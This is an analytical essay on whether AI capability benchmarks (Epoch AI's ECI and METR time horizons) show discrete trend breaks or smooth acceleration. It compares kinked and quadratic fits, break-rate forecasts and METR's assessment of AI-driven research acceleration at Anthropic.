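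A Bayesian analysis handles the search by averaging over possible break dates, so the answer depends on the prior for those dates. For the separate lines in the table, a break anywhere between 20 June and 12 September 2024 gives the same fit, because no AI model set a record in that gap. An analyst who thought a break equally likely on any day between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 would have given the gap a probability of about 1 in 14, while one who was sure from the start that reasoning models caused the break would have given it a probability near 1. Their Bayes factors for the same statistical model and the same scores could differ by a factor of up to 14, which is more than enough to reverse the order of the two best fits. The prior on the change of slope also affects the Bayes factor, as in the six-point example.

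As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a full Bayesian comparison between a break and a smooth bend on the capability data, with explicit priors for both. Korenblit fitted a Bayesian model with a kink but compared it only with a straight line, and Moss's Bayesian model had smooth curves but no kink.

### Does the doubling time keep shrinking?

A more direct test is to drop the data from before the supposed break and fit the trend from later and later start dates. The fitted doubling time should stay constant if there was a single break and keep shrinking if the acceleration is smooth.

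METR's doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 don't provide this test, because all three windows start before or just before the supposed break.

For the ECI, Epoch AI's scores allow several such windows, all ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The last column shows what the quadratic from the previous comparison predicts for the same models:

| First model in the window | Released | Records | Points a year | Quadratic |
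|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 11 | 14.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 8 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 7 | 18.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 5 | 16.7 | 19.7 |

The pace is below the quadratic's prediction in every window, but from the first window to the last it rises by about as much as the quadratic predicts. This rise hints that reasoning models sped up again in late 2025, though it is easy to miss in the endpoints alone, which give almost 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5.

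The hint is too weak to tell a break from a gradual bend. In a quadratic fitted to the 13 reasoning models alone, the pace increases by 2.6 points a year each year, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in such an estimate) of 2.5. One break followed by steady growth predicts an increase of zero, and the quadratic fitted to the whole series predicts 5.0. The estimate is about one standard error from each prediction.

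METR's time horizons, by contrast, are some evidence against smooth acceleration, which predicts that doubling times get shorter. On the enlarged task suite, the time horizon doubled every 83 days from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but every 113 days from then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

But the contrast depends on the one model the two periods share, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If its true horizon was 45 minutes instead of 60, the doubling time was about 95 days in both periods. METR's typical measurement error is larger than that 15-minute difference.

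Published trends also show no clear shortening of the doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* fits one trend to models from 2024 and 2025 and another to those from 2025 alone, and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. The news report based on The Information gives 3.6 months for METR's results of November 2026. By then METR had changed its tasks, and as Kinniment and colleagues note in their title, the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Two similar figures from different sets of tasks are some evidence for a steady pace, but the change in tasks could hide a moderate acceleration.

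The test will become more powerful as data accumulate, because the two views' predictions differ more each year. The frontier should advance by about 24 points between mid-2026 and mid-2027 if the quadratic fitted to the whole ECI series is right, but by about 14 if the pace of the reasoning models continues.

### One frontier, several companies

The frontier combines the work of several companies, so its shape can differ from that of any one company's progress. Suppose two companies each improve at a constant pace, and the faster one overtakes the slower. The frontier follows the slower company until the crossing and the faster one afterwards, so it has a kink even though neither company changed pace.

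In a November 2026 forum comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and took over the frontier, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. On this reading, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, at different times. The second speedup might then reflect the same change in training methods reaching Anthropic later, rather than AI starting to speed up its own development.

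Epoch AI's scores support the difference in timing. OpenAI's best score rose by only 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by 25 in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's best score rose at about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and at 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. That last rate depends heavily on the final model, and would be 16 points a year if the series ended with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Claude Fable 5.

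If companies changed speed at different times, a test on the combined frontier could find one break, several, or what looks like smooth acceleration, depending on who was ahead. Fitting each company separately would avoid this, but each series would be even shorter.

Estimates of Anthropic's recent speedup depend heavily on such choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's 1.9-fold estimate falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. On the ECI frontier, the pace since October 2025 is 1.3 times the pace from o1-mini to GPT-5, close to METR's 1.4-fold estimate for several companies.

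The form of Anthropic's speedup is as uncertain as that of the 2024 speedup. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after the announcement of Claude Mythos, Todd noted that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but seemed to be on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale. Todd thought the most plausible explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run, either of which would produce a jump without a lasting change of pace.

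Later models make a jump alone unlikely, but not a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one then matches the scores quite well. Outsiders can't easily decide between this and METR's larger change of slope. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

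## How the forecasts diverge, and whether to expect more breaks

A kink and a smooth curve can fit the past almost equally well and still forecast very different futures. The six-point example, in which a quantity doubles once a year for two years and then twice a year for three, shows how quickly they part. These are the base-2 logarithms that each fitted shape predicts for later years:

| Year | Straight line | Kink at year 2 | Quadratic | Quadratic minus kink |
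|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 18.0 | 24.3 | 6.3 |

One year ahead, the quadratic and kink forecasts differ by not much more than 0.54 doublings, the error that METR's confidence intervals imply for a single AI model. Five years ahead, the quadratic's forecast is about 78 times the kink's, a gap of 6.3 doublings. By then the quadratic's doubling time has fallen from 4.9 months to 3.0, while the kink's is still six months.

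The kink's forecast is also less certain than the table shows, because the date of the break is uncertain. The forecast for year 10 is 16.8 if the kink is at year 1 and 20.0 if it is at year 4, a ninefold difference in the quantity itself.

Forecasts from real scores diverge in the same way. The kinked line and the quadratic fitted to Epoch AI's record ECI scores from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 differ by only 2.7 points for September 2026. For September 2028, the kinked line predicts 198 and the quadratic 224, a gap wider than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Moss's forecasts from METR's task results diverge similarly, by ten months for a one-month horizon and by two and a half years for a 125-year one.

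### What the break rate does to a forecast

Extending the last segment of a kinked line assumes no further breaks, which is an odd assumption to make after concluding that the trend breaks. A complete forecast from a changepoint model also needs a break rate and some idea of how a new break would change the trend.

Suppose breaks come at random at a rate of λ a year and each one doubles the pace. In the six-point example the current pace is 2 doublings a year, so after N more breaks it is 2 × 2ᴺ. With randomly timed breaks, the average of 2ᴺ after s years is e^(λs). Adding up the expected pace over the next five years gives

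expected doublings = 2(e^(5λ) − 1)/λ.

With λ = 0.2, or one break every five years on average, this comes to 2(e − 1)/0.2, or about 17.2 doublings over five years, compared with 10 if there is no new break. The quadratic adds 16.3 over the same period, so expecting sudden breaks can lead to nearly the same average forecast as expecting smooth acceleration.

The two forecasts differ in how they spread probability around that average. The changepoint model gives a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that no break comes and the quantity doubles exactly ten times. The median is 13.4 doublings, well below the average, because a small chance of two or three early breaks raises the average a lot. The expected value of the quantity itself, rather than its logarithm, is infinite in this model, because the quantity grows so enormously in the rare histories with many early breaks. A forecaster using a model like this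 should therefore report the median and a range.

#### Breaks in either direction

The assumption that every break doubles the pace matters even more than the break rate. This table gives the expected doublings over five years under three assumptions about new breaks:

| Breaks a year | Chance of no break | Each break doubles the pace | Each break doubles or halves it | Each break draws a new pace averaging 1.5 |
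|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 78% | 11.4 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 13.0 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 17.2 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 44.7 | 13.9 | 8.4 |

In the fourth column, speedups and slowdowns are equally likely. The average still rises slightly with the break rate, because doubling the pace adds more than halving it subtracts, but the median stays at 10.

The last column follows the logic of the standard formal treatment. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) extends Chib's model of successive regimes so that new breaks can occur during the forecast period. Each regime has its own parameters, which the model treats as draws from one common distribution. The analyst estimates that distribution, and the typical length of a regime, from the regimes already seen. A program then forecasts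 by simulating many futures. In some of them, a new regime begins with parameters drawn from the common distribution. This method forecast US Treasury bill rates better than a range of alternatives.

In the six-point example, the regimes had paces of 1 and then 2, which average 1.5. If the next regime's pace is a fresh draw around that average, a new break will more often slow growth than speed it up, so more breaks mean fewer expected doublings. This assumption is natural for an interest rate, which tends to come back from extremes. It is much less natural for AI, where each speedup might build on the previous one. Two regimes are too few to show whether paces scatter around an average or climb, so the belief that they climb has to come from an argument about causes.

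### How little the past says about the rate

METR's series began with GPT-2 in February 2019, so by November 2026 it covered 7.75 years. If the only break in that time came in 2024, the best estimate of the break rate is 0.13 a year. With only one event, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.003 to 0.72 a year. Across that interval, the chance of at least one more break in the next five years ranges from under 2% to 97%.

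A Bayesian analyst would combine the count with a prior. With an exponential prior whose average is 1/B a year, and k breaks observed in T years, the chance of no break in the next h years is

((B + T)/(B + T + h))^(k+1).

Here is the chance of at least one break in five years for two priors, depending on whether late 2025 counts as a second break:

| Average rate in the prior | One break so far | Two breaks so far |
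|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 39% | 52% |
| 0.5 a year | 56% | 71% |

Changing the prior affects the answer about as much as adding an extra break. Uncertainty about the rate of breaks also changes the forecast. Suppose the average rate is still 0.2 breaks a year, but the true rate could well be half or twice that (a gamma distribution with shape 2). The chance of no break in five years rises from 37% to 44%, because the rate may be low. If each break doubles the pace, the expected number of doublings over those five years also rises, from 17.2 to 20, because a high rate adds more doublings than a low rate removes.

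The record for training compute is much longer but inconclusive. One break since 1952 would imply a rate of about 0.014 a year, a tenth of the estimate from the time horizon. Counting the slowdown among the largest models around 2018 doubles that rate. But the data before 2010 include only one system every three years, so several short regimes could have gone undetected. Hanson's history of growth modes is longer still and has only two transitions. Analysts looked for breaks in AI capability because the trend had visibly sped up, so a count that starts from those series will probably overstate how often breaks happen.

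#### Breaks that slow a trend

Slowdowns do happen: the 2018 break in the compute of the largest models was one. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar scenario for capability, in which the pace of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and growth begins to slow in 2026, returning to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still have added 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, leaving time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. In the long run, the temporary speedup would therefore have the same effect as a jump equal to two years of growth at the old pace.

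The post connects this scenario with an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. If most of the recent gains came from using more computing power for each answer, growth should soon return to its earlier rate, because compute per answer can't keep rising so much faster than total compute. The post also cites a finding that compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year, which would make that earlier rate the natural one to return to.

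Even a trend that accelerates smoothly can have a built-in limit. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total looks superexponential because its growth rate climbed towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger share of it. That rate can't pass tenfold unless one of the companies speeds up. Neither a quadratic fitted to the total nor a forecast that added a new break every year or two would account for that ceiling.

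### Scoring the forecasts for 2026

The score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a test of the rival trend shapes on data not used to fit them. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models predicted a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model on 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that day, scored 167.

A forecast from June to September is not very demanding, so it helps to go further back. The table gives the scores that four shapes predict for 3 September, first when fitted to the record-setting models up to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and then when fitted to those up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026:

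| Shape | Fitted up to December 2025 | Fitted up to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line since GPT-4 | 162.6 | 164.3 |
| Straight line, reasoning models only | 163.8 | 165.3 |
| Kink in late February 2024 | 167.0 | 166.6 |
| Quadratic | 173.6 | 169.3 |

The December forecast from the kinked line was almost exactly right. The quadratic's forecast was 6.6 points too high, but its standard error was about 4.6 points, so the miss is evidence against the quadratic but doesn't rule it out. Adding the four records from the first half of 2026 also flattened the quadratic, reducing the yearly increase in pace from 7.0 points a year to 5.0. A single break followed by steady growth would have this effect, because the bend becomes a smaller part of the series as the straight stretch after it gets longer.

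This is only one score, though, and it has its own margin of error. The December scores in the comparison also come from a later edition of the index, which Epoch AI had refitted with newer results. And the record rises in jumps. Claude Fable 5's 162.5 was still the record at the start of September, so a forecaster who checked two days before the release would have judged the two straight lines best.

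#### METR's lines in spring 2026

The time horizon should offer a sharper test, since a doubling time of 196 days and one of 89 days differ by more than a factor of two. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the two paces imply these horizons for later models:

| Model | At the pace since 2019 | At the pace since 2024 | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.9 hours | 9.4 hours | 12 hours |
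| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8.6 hours | 15.2 hours | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14.5 hours | 49 hours | about a working week |

All three results are closer to the faster pace, but the first two give almost no evidence for it. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because, as Understanding AI noted, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little with which to set an upper bound. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Both forecasts are inside the interval. A rough calculation that also allows for the error in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon makes the result only about 1.2 times as probable at the faster pace as at the slower one.

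The starting point is just as uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Extrapolated to April, that range becomes 4.5 to 19.5 hours at the slower pace and 8 to 35 hours at the faster one, so METR's estimate of at least 16 hours is consistent with either. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings. The two paces diverge by 2.3 doublings a year, so it would take about 20 months for the forecasts to differ by the width of that interval.

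GPT-6 Astra is better evidence, because by September the forecasts differed by more than a factor of three. But the model's figure comes from Faisal's news report on METR's November results, and METR had changed its tasks by then.

Neither line in this table represents smooth acceleration. If the faster pace is right, that favours a break in 2024 over continued growth at the old pace, but it doesn't show whether the pace has kept rising since.

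### Is there a new break in 2026?

Many people first suspected another break after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain in ECI score since Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. At 89 days a doubling, that much progress would normally take more than eight months, but it came in two. Applying those doublings to Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon implied a horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That estimate now looks too high, since METR's later results reportedly put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, at about a working week.

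Cybersecurity tests, which were central to the claims about Mythos, give mixed evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found the newest models above its earlier trend. But *How good is Mythos?* reports that on CTI-REALM-50, a Microsoft benchmark that models had not yet mastered, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the existing trend predicted. It also argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos, matched it on all of the Institute's evaluations. The strongest version of GPT-5.5 was only about 1.5 points above the trend for reasoning models on the ECI, so if the two models are really equal, Mythos was probably a modest jump at most.

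#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a new break is METR's November assessment, which included models that Anthropic had not released. According to Globaia, a site that charts the findings, METR fitted two slopes to Anthropic's version of the ECI: about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. Their ratio is the 1.9-fold speedup. If both slopes were accurate, a forecast at the new pace would be 14 points higher after one year than one at the old pace.

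In a broader judgement quoted by thezvi, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The 1.4-fold estimate includes other companies' models. Globaia reports METR's view that this estimate may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since been catching up, but may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would have inflated the old scores.

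Whether the speedup will last depends partly on what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It attributes most of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The Indian Express adds that AI's contribution has grown over time. These claims are hard to reconcile with a single constant slope since October 2025. If AI's contribution was small at first and large a year later, either the other causes weakened at the same rate or the total pace kept rising after the break. According to the German translation of its report in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because there is evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further.

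METR's other evidence for AI's role comes from informal polls, in which employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered such answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little effort, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

#### One step or a loop

Norman, Landes and Waterman (2026) argue in *SCHEME, SURA and that METR report* that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. The forecasts from these two explanations diverge as quickly as those from the kink and the curve. If the speedup has already happened and the pace now holds, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth, according to Globaia. If the jump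 came from one larger training run and the true speedup is 1.2- to 1.5-fold, Norman and colleagues would expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

The AI Futures Project's six authors now all expect an AI in 2027 that matches the best human researchers and does all of their coding, provided nobody deliberately slows development. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this at somewhat under 50%. He also questions why one report should change so many forecasts, and asks whether people are really this sensitive "to the exact set of points on the AECI graph" (AECI is Anthropic's version of the index). The break-rate arithmetic suggests that some sensitivity is reasonable, because going from one break to two in METR's series raises the chance of another within five years by 13 to 15 percentage points, even if the estimate of the current pace doesn't change.

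METR saw no clear limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. That is evidence against an early slowdown, but METR's understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and METR was not confident in this conclusion.

#### Anthropic's own test

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, acceleration counts as dramatic if progress has sped up about twofold and stayed there. Published estimates of the speedup have risen toward that threshold, from at least 1.5-fold in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7-fold in the later one for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9-fold in METR's assessment. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already.

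The rising estimates may reflect better data about one past change rather than continuing acceleration. The three figures share most of their data, and the 95% interval for METR's figure (1.5 to 2.8) includes the other two, as well as values on both sides of 2. It is also hard to tell whether an acceleration is "sustained", because a jump raises the slope of any line fitted across it. Only a longer stretch of scores after the jump would show whether the pace itself had changed.

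METR has also criticized how Anthropic presents its pace. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR said the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

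Outsiders can't check METR's own conclusion either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself asks for much more concrete evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

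#### The November record

Public scores may soon help decide between the forecasts. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, at 174 on the ECI. The reasoning trend implied about 168 for that date and the smooth quadratic curve about 173.5, so at first glance the quadratic fits this score better.

Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, and only the two models that anchor the scale keep their scores. The other models' scores can move further apart or closer together. GPT-4 scores 122 instead of 126 in the edition that Globaia uses, so the newer scale spreads scores further apart, at least at the lower end. A forecast made on one edition therefore can't be fairly scored on another.

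Within the new edition, the record rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 a year from there to GPT-5, and 19 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. These rates depend on four models, but they look more like one speedup in 2024 than like steady acceleration. The year after GPT-4 also looks less flat than in the earlier edition, which weakens the argument that the 2024 change was too abrupt for a quadratic to fit.

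### Why a break shows up late

On the day of a kink, nothing observable happens. The series is exactly where the old trend said it would be, and the difference builds up only as time passes. If the pace rises by D a year, the series lies D × T above the old line after T years. Suppose new observations come at r a year, each with a typical error of s, and the analyst already knows the old line exactly. Then the logarithm of the ratio by which the data favour the break is, on average,

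r D² T³ / 6s².

For the data to be 20 times as probable under the break, this has to reach about 3. Solving for T gives the typical delay:

T = (18s² / rD²)^(1/3).

The table assumes seven record scores a year for the ECI and five for the time horizon, roughly their recent rates:

| Change of pace | Typical error | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, from 14 to 19 points a year | 2 points | 9 months |
| ECI, from 6 to 14 points a year | 2 points | 6 to 7 months |
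| Anthropic's index, from 15 to 29 points a year | 2 points | 4 to 5 months |
| Time horizon, doubling time from 196 to 89 days | 0.54 doublings | 7 months |
| The same, with errors as large as for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.95 doublings | 10 months |

Because of the cube root, better measurement helps less than one might hope. Halving the error shortens the delay by only 37%.

Real delays are longer, because the analyst doesn't know the old line exactly and has to search for the date of the break. A sensible prior also raises the amount of evidence needed. With a break rate of 0.2 a year, the chance that a break occurred in the last six months is below 10%, and data ten times as likely under a break as under no break raise it to only just over 50%. Some methods can't detect a recent break at all. Epoch AI's two-segment fit excluded break dates in the last tenth of the series, which in a five-year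 series means the last six months.

The 2024 break took much longer than seven months to establish. About a year after most estimates place the break, Kwa and colleagues still could not tell faster growth from noise, and Epoch AI used scores up to December 2025 to estimate its date.

A jump is easier to notice than a kink because the series leaves the old line at once, but it is harder to interpret. The first model's score above the old line could be luck, a lasting jump or the start of a steeper line, and scores from later models are needed to tell which.

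The public also has to wait for models to be released. By the time METR published its assessment, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, the first of them in July. If a second speedup of the same size began inside Anthropic in October 2026, it would probably not stand out in the company's internal scores until about March 2027, and it would take longer to appear in outside scores.
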